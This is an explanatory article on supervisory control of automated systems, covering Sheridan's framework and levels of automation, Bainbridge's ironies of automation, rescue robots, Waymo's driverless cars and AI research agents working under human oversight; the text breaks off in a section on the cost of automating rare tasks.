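# Supervisory control of autonomous systems: why people are kept as monitors and how the role changes their work

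## What supervisory control is

In supervisory control, a person instructs a machine, monitors it and intervenes when needed, while the machine itself closes the control loop. Closing a control loop means repeatedly measuring what is happening, comparing it with a target and correcting the difference. Airline pilots work this way for most of a flight. Before departure, they enter a route and a cruising altitude into the flight management computer. Soon after take-off, they engage the autopilot, which reads the aircraft's height and heading many times a second and moves the control surfaces to follow the plan. The pilots watch the instruments, enter a new altitude when air traffic control assigns one, and take over the controls if the aircraft does something they did not want.

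Engineers use the same arrangement in power stations, chemical plants, ships, spacecraft and factory robots, and more recently in driverless cars and software agents. It suits machines that can do much of a task but not all of it. It also gives a person the odd role of attending to a machine without operating it, and researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) have spent decades asking how well people can do this. Some of them, including David Woods, argue that automation changes human work instead of removing it.

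Much of the vocabulary comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop held for the US National Research Council, gives "supervisory control" a strict and a broad sense. In the strict sense, people set a computer's starting conditions, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop through its own sensors and effectors (the motors, valves and other devices that act on the world). In the broad sense, the computer need only condense raw data into a display or expand a short command into many detailed actions, even if it gets no immediate feedback on the results. The supervisor may not be able to tell which kind of machine is at work, because everything they see and do passes through the computer.

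The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The more capable the staff, the less the manager has to get involved.

Under manual control, the person closes the loop, as when a pilot landing by hand in gusty wind sees each lurch and corrects it. Under full automation, nobody oversees the machine while it runs. The step from supervisory control to full automation can be small. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest case of supervisory control is a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses a button to reverse the automatic doors. If a sensor in the door frame replaces the attendant, the lift becomes fully automatic.

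Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, places supervisory control one step short of full autonomy. *Telerobotics* (2016), a handbook chapter on robots that people control from a distance, places it at the end of a scale that starts with direct control. The chapter's scale leaves out full autonomy because telerobotics presupposes a human operator.

### Moving a hand on the Moon

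Supervisory control grew out of the difficulty of operating mechanical hands over long distances. In the early 1940s R. C. Goertz began developing manipulators for nuclear laboratories. An operator moved one arm, and a second arm copied the motion and passed back any resistance it met. This works well over short distances. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, considered what would happen if the second arm were on the Moon, where a signal takes about 2.6 seconds to go out and return, or on Mars, where it takes at least 188 seconds.

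William Ferrell had already found that operators facing such a delay stop steering continuously. They make a short move without feedback, wait for the picture to catch up, and then make the next one. This keeps them accurate but takes longer. If a job takes *N* of these moves and the round trip takes *d* seconds, the operator spends *N* × *d* seconds waiting. A job of twenty moves involves 52 seconds of waiting on the Moon and more than an hour on Mars. Engineers cannot shorten *d*, so they can cut the waiting only by reducing *N*, which means letting each command cover more of the job. With four commands instead of twenty, the wait for Mars would be about twelve and a half minutes.

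A machine given a larger command must work out for itself how to complete it. Ferrell and Sheridan thought that a robot handling every contingency alone would need the supervisor's goals and abilities for tasks that nobody had defined in advance. They instead proposed two levels of control: a computer at the remote site would process feedback and make routine decisions, and a person would occasionally set subgoals, adjust the machine's settings and make up for its limited judgement. They also gave the operator a local computer with a model of the distant arm, so the operator could see a predicted result before the real one arrived.

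Besides guarding against mistakes, the supervisor can divide a problem into parts that are easier for the computer to solve. Ferrell and Sheridan imagined a gripper that has to move block A across a table while block B stands in the way. The gripper and each block can be in any of ten positions along each of two axes, and the jaws are either open or closed, so a computer searching the whole problem has to deal with 2 × 10² × 10² × 10², or two million, possible states. If the supervisor first says "move B over there" and then "now move A", the computer has to do only two searches of 20,000 states each. Knowing to move B first makes the problem small enough for a computer of the 1960s.

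An experiment in the same laboratory gave an early indication of how the role would affect operators. S. G. McCandlish simulated a manipulator on a computer and asked practised operators to move a block from one hole to another using as few commands as possible. He then offered them automatic routines for parts of the task. The routines eventually reduced the number of commands, but not at first, because people used the help to make the task easier and did worse on the parts they still performed by hand. When a routine had bugs, the operators kept calling up the display to check that the routine was still working.

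### The loop and the supervisor's functions

Sheridan later divided the machine's side of supervisory control between two computers. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), a history of the period from 1940 to 1985, calls them the human-interactive computer, which communicates with the person, and the task-interactive computer, which runs the process and may be far from the person. On an airliner, the flight management computer and its panels roughly correspond to the first, and the autopilot to the second.

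Inagaki (2018), in *監視制御とは*, a short Japanese introduction to the subject, describes how instructions and information pass between the human operator, the human-interactive computer and the task-interactive computer. A change of altitude can illustrate the process. The pilot enters 37,000 feet, and the human-interactive computer interprets the entry and passes it on as a target. The task-interactive computer raises the nose, reads its sensors and keeps correcting until the aircraft levels off. Meanwhile, it sends signals about the aircraft's state to the human-interactive computer, which converts them into a form the pilot can understand at a glance. The pilot checks this information and either lets the system continue or gives it a new instruction.

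In Sheridan's history, this division came late. People first did the task by hand, then through displays and controls. Engineers next added computers between the person and the task to process the information and carry out commands without checking the result. Later, computers also answered the operator's questions and used feedback to control the task themselves for short periods. Engineers then separated the two computers, and in the last stage one person supervises several machines.

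A supervisor cannot follow everything in a complex, partly autonomous system, and so relies heavily on what the human-interactive computer shows. Sheridan and Hennessy wanted the computer to give only the information a decision requires, draw attention to failures, and suggest courses of action or show their likely results. They added that the computer would need a model of its own workings to do this, and would also need a model of the supervisor's preferences to support that person's strategy. Few flight decks of the 1980s came close to meeting these requirements.

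The person's side of the loop has its own steps. Sheridan, in *Automation*, lists six: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning. On the flight they look like this:

- **Planning:** the crew choose a route with the weather and fuel in mind, and decide which parts of the flight to leave to the autopilot.
- **Programming:** they enter the route and the altitudes.
- **Monitoring:** they compare what the aircraft is doing with what they asked for, and make small adjustments.
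- **Diagnosing:** the aircraft turns away from the route, and they work out whether a sensor has failed, someone mistyped a waypoint, or the computer is following an instruction they had forgotten.
- **Intervening:** they correct the entry, or disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand.
- **Learning:** they check that kind of entry differently on the next flight.

Sheridan and Hennessy listed only five functions in 1984, and diagnosis was not a separate one. They also noticed that the functions run on different timescales. Monitoring and small adjustments follow each other within moments, an intervention leads to new instructions after a longer interval, and learning feeds into planning over an even longer period.

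Under supervisory control, the machine may handle emergencies as well as routine work. In the nuclear plants that Sheridan and Hennessy described, automatic equipment responds to the most extreme abnormalities by inserting control rods and injecting coolant. The operators take the follow-up actions and manage the less threatening failures by themselves.

### Levels of automation

How much of a decision a designer gives to the computer can vary a great deal. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, graded the possibilities in ten steps while studying remotely operated undersea vehicles. Most later writers use a condensed version of the list:

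| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
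| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The list became extremely popular, especially with people planning military robots. In 2012 the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, written by a task force of advisers to the US Department of Defense, bluntly argued that the armed services had mistaken a descriptive vocabulary for a development roadmap. Planners had come to believe that a vehicle operates at a single level, that autonomy means handing a complete task to a computer, and that each level is harder to reach than the one below. But a real mission consists of many functions running at once, and each can have its own division of labour, which may change from minute to minute. The airliner's autopilot, for example, corrects the heading without the pilot's approval, while its flight computer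 holds a proposed change of route until the pilot accepts it, so the aircraft as a whole has no single level.

The task force blamed roadmaps of this kind for brittle machines, which perform well in the conditions their builders foresaw but fail suddenly just outside them. It also blamed the roadmaps for the extra staff then needed to fill the gaps. Its statement that "all systems are supervised by humans to some degree" is a fair warning to commanders, but it is too sweeping if applied to every decision a system makes while running.

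In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) went back to the original table, which filled three pages and had separate columns for what the person does and what the computer does. Its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Later authors contributed to the misreading by dropping the person's column and applying the rest to whole systems. Sheridan himself remarked that readers had taken the levels more seriously than he expected.

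Johnson and colleagues also objected, more fundamentally, that the levels do not reliably run from less autonomy to more. A computer that shortlists options appears low on the scale, but if the person has no other way to learn the options, the computer has in effect made most of the decision. A single number also does not separate self-sufficiency, what a machine can do unaided, from self-directedness, what it is permitted to do without asking. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues give the example of NASA's early Mars rovers. The rovers could have done more alone, but engineers kept them under close direction because a mistake would have had such serious consequences.

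Some researchers still defend the idea of levels, mostly those who want to predict how people perform. Mica Endsley and David Kaber drew up their own scale in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) and used it to explore intermediate levels as a way to keep the operator involved. Designers had usually given each task entirely to either the person or the machine. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a related measure, the degree of automation, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They argue that a higher degree improves performance and lightens the workload as long as the automation works as intended. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, accepts that the model needs refining before it can help designers much.

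Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, recommends using levels of automation at the start of a project, when a team is listing the feasible ways to divide the work, and again in detailed design, when the team combines a more descriptive version of the levels with several other methods. Kaber also reports Mary Cummings's view that levels are useful only for classifying systems. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that levels predict how people behave in complex workplaces at all. Wickens and colleagues reply that Jamieson and Skraaning have not properly tested this in such workplaces.

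These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Wickens and Endsley defend levels as one variable in a model of human performance, while the task force attacked them as a plan for buying robots. Levels can be useful for research even if they are useless for procurement. It is still unclear whether they predict much in a real control room.

### In, on and out of the loop

A coarser set of terms describes only the person's part in a decision as it is being made. A person is in the loop if the system cannot proceed until they act, on the loop if they can watch and override it, and out of the loop if they have no part in the decision. Levels one to five keep the person in the loop. Level six is the clearest case of being on the loop, since the action goes ahead unless someone stops it. From level seven up, the person has no say in the individual decision, but may still be on the loop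 for the mission as a whole if they see the results in time and can shut the machine off.

These labels therefore apply to individual decisions rather than whole machines. A pilot is in the loop for a change of route, on the loop for the autopilot's steady corrections, and out of the loop for the continuous metering of fuel to the engines. NASA designed its Remote Agent software, which Bradshaw and colleagues discuss, to direct distant spacecraft with people out of the loop, because signals would have taken too long to travel to Earth and back when a problem was urgent. Ferrell and Sheridan kept a supervisor because of this kind of delay, whereas NASA did without one for urgent decisions, though people on Earth still chose where the spacecraft went and why.

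Researchers also say a person is "out of the loop" when they have lost track of what the machine is doing. A pilot with full authority to override the autopilot is formally on the loop, but can still be out of the loop in this sense.

Monitoring is only one of the supervisor's six functions, although the phrase "on the loop" can make it sound like the whole job. It is the most constant of the six. Sheridan and Hennessy marked it as relevant during start-up, normal running, faults and maintenance. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types*, which deals with cars, lists monitor and supervisor as different roles, alongside operator and passenger. A pilot trained only to monitor would see the aircraft turn the wrong way but would not know which entry in the flight computer had caused it.

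## Why machines fall short and people are brought back

Designers usually aim to build a machine that can do the job without a supervisor, then put it to work and find that it cannot do quite enough. David Woods summarized this experience as "Robin Murphy's law", named after an American roboticist who has spent much of her career taking robots to disaster sites. According to this law, any robots used in the field will be less autonomous than their developers planned, and this will create or worsen a shortage of ways to coordinate with the people involved.

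Woods, Tittle and colleagues (2004) stated the law in *Envisioning human-robot coordination in future operations*, which argues that developers underestimate how much coordination with people their machines will need in complex settings. Woods calls these people "problem holders", because they answer for the outcome whatever the machine does. The argument behind the law runs roughly like this:

1. Designers build a machine for the conditions they can foresee.
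2. In use, the machine meets other conditions, and often cannot tell that it has.
3. Someone or something still has to finish the job in those conditions, or at least bring it to a safe end.
4. Only a person can do that.
5. So a person has to be available, with some way of knowing what the machine is doing and of redirecting it.

The first four lines are premises and the fifth is the conclusion. The premises hold only in some settings, which is why airliners still have pilots but lifts no longer have attendants.

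### Robots at the World Trade Center

Within six hours of the attack of 11 September 2001, the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue had responded to the collapse of the World Trade Center, the first known use of robots in search and rescue. *Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) describes the next ten days. Tracked robots, most the size of a shoebox, went between five and twenty metres into the rubble, where a camera on a pole could see only about two. The robots found human remains but no survivors.

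Operators steered every robot by remote control because, according to Murphy, the rubble was more complex than anyone had expected, the sensors were too limited, and rescue workers did not trust full autonomy. Some useful software existed. One prototype robot could detect that it had flipped over and turn itself upright. At a fire academy a year earlier, researchers in Murphy's field had demonstrated programs that detected skin colour, heat and movement. But the software would not run on the prototype's successor, and the small robots that did most of the searching had no interface for computer control.

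Most of the robots also needed two people, one to drive and another to handle the cable that carried power and instructions. On an average run of under seven minutes, the second person pulled the cable nearly eight times to stop it tangling and used it another nine times to help the robot climb or descend. The robots had little automation, but even that caused confusion. Experienced operators kept adjusting the headlights to get a better view, although they knew that the camera compensated for changes in brightness and so cancelled most of the effect.

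In *Professor Robin Murphy*, an interview with Donaldson, Murphy recalls that her group first assumed its robots would all be autonomous. One of the group's biggest findings was that people and robots had to work together. *Up from the Rubble*, which draws on three disasters and nine field exercises, found that the main obstacle to autonomy was working out what the robot was looking at, rather than steering it. Two operators working together were nine times more likely to find a victim than one.

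This is good evidence about disasters, but it supports the law less directly than its name suggests. Nobody had installed the autonomy on the robots at the World Trade Center, so they show how far the research was from being used in the field, not how it would have performed there.

Disasters are also among the hardest tests for autonomous systems. *A User-Centric Perspective on Robust Autonomy in Unstructured Environments* (Murphy, 2019) lists five things that can differ from normal: the robot, its task, its surroundings, the operator and the operator's surroundings. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, the team used an existing robot, but the task and both sets of surroundings were new, and the operators were jet-lagged, wore protective equipment and went through another major earthquake. A metro train, by contrast, does much the same thing in much the same tunnel every day.

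### Literal-minded machines

Woods gives a more general explanation in *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems* (2015). He describes machines as literal-minded, meaning they cannot detect whether their model of the world matches the world they are in. He traces the idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who contrasted artificial agents with people in 1950. People notice context and have a stake in how things turn out.

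A thermostat shows how a machine can follow its rule correctly and still fail. Suppose the target is 20 degrees and the sensor has drifted so that it reads three degrees too high. When the room is at 17 degrees, the sensor reads 20. The thermostat subtracts the reading from the target, gets zero and switches off the heating. More readings from the same sensor will not reveal the mistake, but someone sitting in the room knows that something is wrong because they are cold.

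Woods calls the mismatch a context gap and says that the person's role is to repair it. The thermostat's gap comes from a faulty reading, but a machine with perfect sensors can have one too. After floods on the Blanco River in Texas in 2015, volunteers with drones collected many images in the search for 21 missing people. Researchers hoped that computer vision could examine the images, but it did not work. Murphy attributes the failure to differences in season and vegetation. The software could still process every image, but its model of a normal riverbank did not match this one.

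Autonomous systems are brittle because they act on a model of the world. Under expected conditions, the model matches the world, so acting on it works well. When conditions fall outside that range, the machine keeps doing what would have been right in the world it was built for. There may be no gradual decline to warn anyone, because the machine measures its success using the same model. After an accident, the developers can truthfully report that the system performed as designed, and the blame then tends to fall on the people who did not step in.

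Woods argues that developers keep running into this problem partly because of what he calls Doyle's catch, after the control engineer John Doyle. Simulation and prototyping tools have become so good that a team can demonstrate almost anything if it makes the conditions ideal enough. Such a demonstration is little evidence of how the machine will cope elsewhere. Woods has mocked the usual response, "A little more technology will be enough, this time," since 1984.

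Sometimes, though, a little more technology is enough. A second thermometer across the room would show that the first was drifting. Engineers routinely add independent sensors, plausibility checks and programs that flag unusual inputs. Each relies on its own model, so it can miss problems too, but the remaining gap may rarely matter.

People's models can also be wrong. A robot at the World Trade Center filmed three sets of remains in a single view, but task force members identified only one, despite watching the tape repeatedly. Firefighters in Florida noticed the others later, when reviewing the recording away from the site. Murphy concluded that tired people may need the computer's help to see what is in front of them. Whether a person will do better than a literal-minded machine depends on what the person can see, how much time they have and whether they have information that the machine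 lacks.

### What the designer could not automate

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had already examined the problem from the designer's side in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper deals mainly with chemical plants and other continuous industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge uses "irony" to mean a result that is the direct opposite of what one might expect.

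Bainbridge describes a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and therefore wants to eliminate the job. She points out that designers make mistakes too, and that these can be a major source of trouble in a plant. More importantly, a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves that person the tasks the designer "cannot think how to automate". The operator can end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for doing them.

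Automation might handle a plant's normal running and shutdown, for instance, while operators still have to start it up and deal with abnormal conditions. Few people would deliberately design a job around these tasks, which have little in common except that they were hard to automate. The operators also lose the routine work that would have kept them familiar with the plant.

Bainbridge and Woods describe different kinds of shortfall. In Murphy's law, developers expect the machine to do something and find out in the field that it cannot. In Bainbridge's plants, the designers often know exactly which tasks they have left out. They may even know how to automate them but find that the product is not valuable enough to justify the cost. Better technology is therefore less likely to refute her version, since a task can stay with a person just because the person is cheaper. Her kind of shortfall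 is also easier to fix, because a designer who knows in advance which tasks will be left over can plan a sensible job around them.

### What a machine can do and what it may do

A machine can also fall short of full autonomy because people don't let it use the abilities it has. Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish self-sufficiency, what a machine can do, from self-directedness, what people permit it to do. A machine with little of either is a burden because its operator has to look after it constantly, as at the World Trade Center. Bradshaw and colleagues call it over-trust when people permit a machine to do more than it is capable of, and under-reliance when they permit less.

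The early Mars rovers are an example of under-reliance, because NASA's engineers let them do much less on their own than they were capable of. As a result, the rovers made slow progress and took up a lot of staff time on Earth.

This was not obviously a mistake. Suppose that each drive without detailed instructions carried a one in a thousand chance of losing the rover. Over 200 drives, the chance of losing it would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. That is a large risk to take to save some engineers' time when no one can go and pull the rover out of the sand. With a thousand cheap rovers, the same risk might be acceptable. How much freedom a machine should have therefore depends on how serious a failure would be as well as how often it fails. Mars rovers can, however, put themselves into a safe mode and restart without human approval. It makes sense to let a machine stop on its own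 long before it is allowed to explore.

*The autonomy paradox* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) cites the USS Vincennes as an example of over-trust. The American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to the article, the ship's Aegis combat system identified the airliner as a fighter, and a tired crew was reluctant to overrule it. This is a poor example, because the US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The article itself mentions that the crew may have unconsciously altered information to fit the attack they expected. If so, they might have done better to trust the computer more.

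In 2003, a Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew fired, killing both airmen. A specialist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years wrote in a 2017 paper for CNAS, a Washington think tank, that the experience had made him less optimistic about near-autonomous systems. He came to think that the technology might be the easiest part to get right, and the people and organisations around it the hardest.

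Over-trust and under-reliance call for opposite remedies, which complicates Murphy's law. If a machine cannot do the job, developers can improve it or give a person more of the work. If the machine can do the job but nobody allows it to, more engineering may achieve very little, and the operators need evidence that they can rely on it. The two situations look alike from the outside because in both, a person is doing something the machine was supposed to do.

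### The shortfall in AI research

Software agents also fall short of working alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. A researcher who hands over ten such tasks can expect four or five to be completed, and has to check which ones were.

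The agents' success rate varies widely with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring model training but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing code for inference (running a finished model for its users). Bainbridge's operators had to monitor the machine because that was the work left after automation, whereas at OpenAI people are still needed for some of the building, and monitoring is one of the things agents do best.

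Anthropic's figures appear to point the other way, but the two companies measured different things. OpenAI counted tasks that agents finished unaided, while Anthropic counted code written by its model Claude, however much guidance its engineers had given. Claude now writes 90 per cent of the company's code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), which describes the documents Anthropic filed before its stock market listing. Infobae's October 2026 report on the same filing, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*, describes engineers who increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. In supervisory control terms, they have moved from doing the task to planning, programming and monitoring it.

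Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, as Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports, but people still supervise that work.

These agents only partly fit Woods's description of literal-minded machines. They can act on a loosely worded request that no robot of 2004 could have handled, and can sometimes detect that a request does not make sense. But their abilities are still uneven, so someone has to know that an agent is good at one task and bad at another that looks no harder. The boundary between what agents did well and what they did badly had moved a long way from March to October.

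### Machines that lost their operators

The best evidence against the argument is that people do get removed. Automatic lifts need no attendant. Line 14 of the Paris metro has run without drivers since it opened in 1998. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, gives more than half a million rides a week with nobody at the wheel. Even Bradshaw and colleagues, who think full autonomy is barely possible, accept that there is a good case for minimising human involvement in some factory jobs.

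Driverless cars can perform well in real traffic without an operator. In November 2026, *Fortune* published Waymo's comparison of its cars with human drivers, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, the cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

The lift, the metro and the robotaxi are alike mainly in that each operates in a bounded setting. A lift travels up and down one shaft and stops at a fixed set of floors. Before the Paris metro converted its old Line 1 to driverless trains, it put doors along the platform edges to keep people and their belongings off the track. This change to the stations made the trains' simple model of them accurate, so engineers did not have to program the trains to handle every possible person on the rails. Waymo cannot close off streets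 in this way, but it chooses which cities, and which roads within them, its cars will serve.

A machine that can stop safely often does not need a person ready to finish the job. A vehicle that cannot continue needs a minimal risk condition, a safe stopped state that it can reach by itself. A lift can halt in its shaft, and a robotaxi can pull over to the kerb. The passengers may be annoyed and late, but they are not in much danger, and a person can sort out the problem without having to act within seconds.

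Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that automatic shutdown is the straightforward solution when stopping a process is simple and cheap. Processes that must keep going, such as flying an aircraft, are more difficult. If the process can safely wait several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is happening and act. But some systems, such as pressurised-water reactors, can fail within seconds, too fast for any operator to respond. She argued that these need a reliable automatic response whatever it costs, and that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

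A change of setting can remove these advantages. *Fortune* also reports that on 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a section closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and no cars collided. After the ban, it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, but its cars continued to run on city streets.

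The patrol cars are a good example of a context gap. Most drivers understand that they should stay behind police vehicles moving slowly across the lanes, but a car that does not recognise the manoeuvre may mistake them for slow traffic with room to pass. The behaviour fits this explanation, though it is unclear whether this is what happened inside Waymo's software. Stopping is also a worse option on a freeway than on a city street, because a stationary car in a fast lane is a hazard.

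The crash record remains valid despite the freeway ban, because an injury rate averages over every mile and can be excellent even if the cars handle a rare situation badly. Anyone deciding whether to ride in a robotaxi should care most about the average, but a regulator also has to consider rare situations, especially when a whole fleet runs the same software and many cars could make the same mistake on the same day. California reduced the cars' autonomy on freeways and left it unchanged on other roads. Banning them from all freeways was a broad restriction, but it was still more precise than putting a driver back in every car.

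### Where the work goes

Supporters of Murphy's law reply that the work has moved and people have moved with it. A driverless metro has controllers who watch the line, staff who help passengers and technicians who maintain the trains. Robotaxi companies have remote staff who advise stuck cars, depot workers who charge, clean and repair the vehicles, and road crews who collect the ones that cannot move. Bainbridge quotes an observation from 1975 that even highly automated electricity networks need people for supervision, adjustment, maintenance, expansion and improvement.

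Armed Forces Journal claims that systems designed to reduce the need for human operators require more people to support them. Its example is military drones, which have no crew on board but need several shifts of operators, maintenance workers and intelligence analysts on the ground. The claim was plausible for drones in 2011, because they could stay up much longer than a pilot could and collected far more video than anyone had before. But much of the extra labour came from the extra surveillance, so a fair comparison would be with the number of people needed to get the same hours of video from crewed aircraft.

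Some of this work persists even when a machine is very good, because rare failures add up across a large fleet. The roboticist Rodney Brooks estimates that a robot technology takes ten or more years after a laboratory demonstration to work 99.9 per cent of the time, and about another decade for each further nine. A fleet that gave 500,000 rides a week and completed 99.9 per cent of them without help would still need a person 500 times a week. At 99.99 per cent, it would need one 50 times. These numbers are illustrative, not Waymo's, but they show how a passenger can go for years without seeing a problem while the company needs someone on duty every hour of the day.

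The reply is right about where people end up, but it can be applied too broadly. A mechanic who services a lift once a month does not supervise its journeys. People build and repair every machine, so if every mechanic, cleaner and software engineer counts as evidence that the machine needs people, no machine could ever count against the law. Woods's argument implies only that somebody must be ready to step in while the machine is working. A lift hardly needs this, apart from someone to answer the alarm, while a robotaxi needs it now and then and the drone of 2011 needed it all the time. Even when a robotaxi's stop barely inconveniences its passenger, it can disrupt everyone else, as when Waymo's cars blocked junctions during a San Francisco blackout.

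Moving the work to remote staff also changes how many people it needs. A lift attendant could serve only one lift at a time, and a taxi driver can drive only one taxi, but a remote worker who helps a car for two minutes can then help another. Most of the original jobs may therefore disappear, even if some human role remains in every case.

### A law, a tendency or a forecast

The maxim that any deployment will fall short does not hold as a law, because the trains on Line 14 do what their designers meant them to do. It is also hard to test, because it measures a machine against its developers' ambitions and so is partly about their optimism. A team can easily meet its target by promising little, but if it promises a car that can drive anywhere, it will miss the target even if the car is a great success in several cities.

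Predictions about what particular machines can't do become outdated, sometimes quickly. In 2011, Armed Forces Journal predicted that engineers could solve the main problems of self-sufficiency and self-directedness within ten years. At the time, getting a humanoid robot to turn, find a football and kick it reliably was still a challenge at the leading international competition. The prediction was too optimistic for robots in general but nearly right for cars, since Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020. The journal also said that it might be impossible to design machines that understand context and what people intend. This was too pessimistic, at least about intent, because an agent that completes nearly half of its multi-hour research tasks from an instruction has understood a good deal of what the researcher wanted.

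Machines tend to fall short, and the tendency is fairly strong when they enter a setting for the first time, when the setting keeps changing, and when stopping causes serious problems. All three conditions applied to rescue robots, and all three apply more to freeways than to city streets. Once machines work well in one setting, developers send them into the next, so the shortfall can reappear even while the technology steadily improves.

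The law's claim about coordination may hold true for longer than its claim about autonomy. *A Network-Based Framework for Modeling and Analyzing Human–Robot Coordination Strategies* (2025) still uses disaster robotics to test a method for working out how much coordination a design will require before the system is built. The method would be useful even if the robot did everything it was designed to do, because rescuers would still have to tell it where to search, understand what it had found and move it out of the way when they started to dig.

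## The reasons given for making a person the supervisor

Some systems have a human supervisor because the machine cannot do the whole job, but employers, legislators and the public often want one even when it can. They give five main reasons. People can handle events that nobody foresaw. Automating the last few cases may cost more than it saves. The public may refuse to accept a dangerous system with nobody in charge. Someone has to be responsible for what happens. And in some settings, the law requires a person.

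People often give these reasons together, as if one supervisor could satisfy them all. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) studies how the law treats people who take part in algorithmic decisions. It argues that policymakers who insist on a human rarely explain what that person is meant to do. Unless they do, nobody can tell whether adding the person has worked.

### Events that nobody foresaw

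The National Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005), the summary of a workshop supported by the US Army's research laboratory, calls it essential to keep operators in the control loop because a military robot faces an intelligent opponent. The opponent can look for situations the robot's designers missed, whereas early roboticists had only nature to contend with and could hope to build machines that coped alone. Even without an opponent, the Army's experimental ground vehicles needed some help. In 600 kilometres of trials, they drove themselves for 93 per cent of the distance at one site and 96 per cent at another, and people stepped in for one to three minutes at a time.

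Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, gives engineers a way to work out which parts of a job need a person. She starts with the engineer Jens Rasmussen's division of behaviour into skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based, and adds expertise at the top. Flying involves all four:

- Skill-based work is automatic after enough practice. A pilot holding a heading notices a deviation and corrects it.
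- Rule-based work follows a procedure. An engine light comes on, and the pilot finds the right checklist. The difficulty is recognising which procedure applies, since one alarm can indicate several failures.
- Knowledge-based work relies on a mental model of the situation to choose a plan. In 2009, US Airways flight 1549 lost all engine power, and the captain had to decide whether to try for an airport or land on the Hudson River. He chose the river.
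- Expertise comes from using such knowledge under very different conditions. A pilot who has dealt with many failures is more expert than one who has flown the same hours without any.

Uncertainty usually increases as work moves from skills to rules, knowledge and expertise, because more of the situation is unknown or hard to measure. Cummings considers skill-based work the best candidate for automation, provided the sensors are reliable. Machines may also take over rule-based work if engineers have established and tested the rules. In knowledge-based work, computers can gather and filter information for a person. Experts should still make the decisions that need expertise, working jointly with a computer.

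Poor sensing can make even a simple skill hard to automate. Most drivers can easily follow a traffic officer's gestures, but this was extremely difficult for driverless cars in 2014 because computer vision was not good enough. An autopilot, by contrast, can hold an aircraft's height and heading better than a pilot can, because instruments measure both very precisely.

Cummings also thinks that people and machines often do better together. On flight 1549, for example, the captain chose to land on the river while the aircraft's computers worked out the best gliding speed. In an experiment on searching with several robots, letting the operator coach the automation improved results by up to 50 per cent over automation alone.

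In *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), the National Academies' record of a workshop on drones, Cummings still recommended full automation for the simplest work and a person wherever uncertainty was likely. She reported a small experiment in which supervisory control helped drone operators under normal conditions but could slow them down in a simulated accident, though they did no worse than under manual control.

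Recent AI challenges the highest levels of Cummings's scheme the most. In 2014 she wrote that knowledge-based reasoning and true expertise were beyond computers "for now" and that progress was slow. OpenAI's research agents now do some of the work she reserved for experts, including much that requires a plan rather than a checklist. But a Waymo car tried to drive around the highway patrol, which most drivers would know not to do.

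The type of thinking a task requires has therefore become a poor guide to whether a person or a machine should do it, but uncertainty is still a good one. It matters whether the machine has reliable information about its situation and whether someone can check its answer before acting on it.

The argument also supports choosing an expert as the supervisor. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 in 2009, the pilots were on board to handle the unforeseen, but Cummings concludes that they lacked the knowledge and experience to cope.

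### The cost of the last few cases

Bainbridge points out that some tasks are not worth the cost of automating. Suppose a plant starts up four times a year, and each startup takes two operators ten hours at £50 an hour each. Their labour costs £4,000 a year, so a £400,000 system to replace them would take 100 years to pay for itself.

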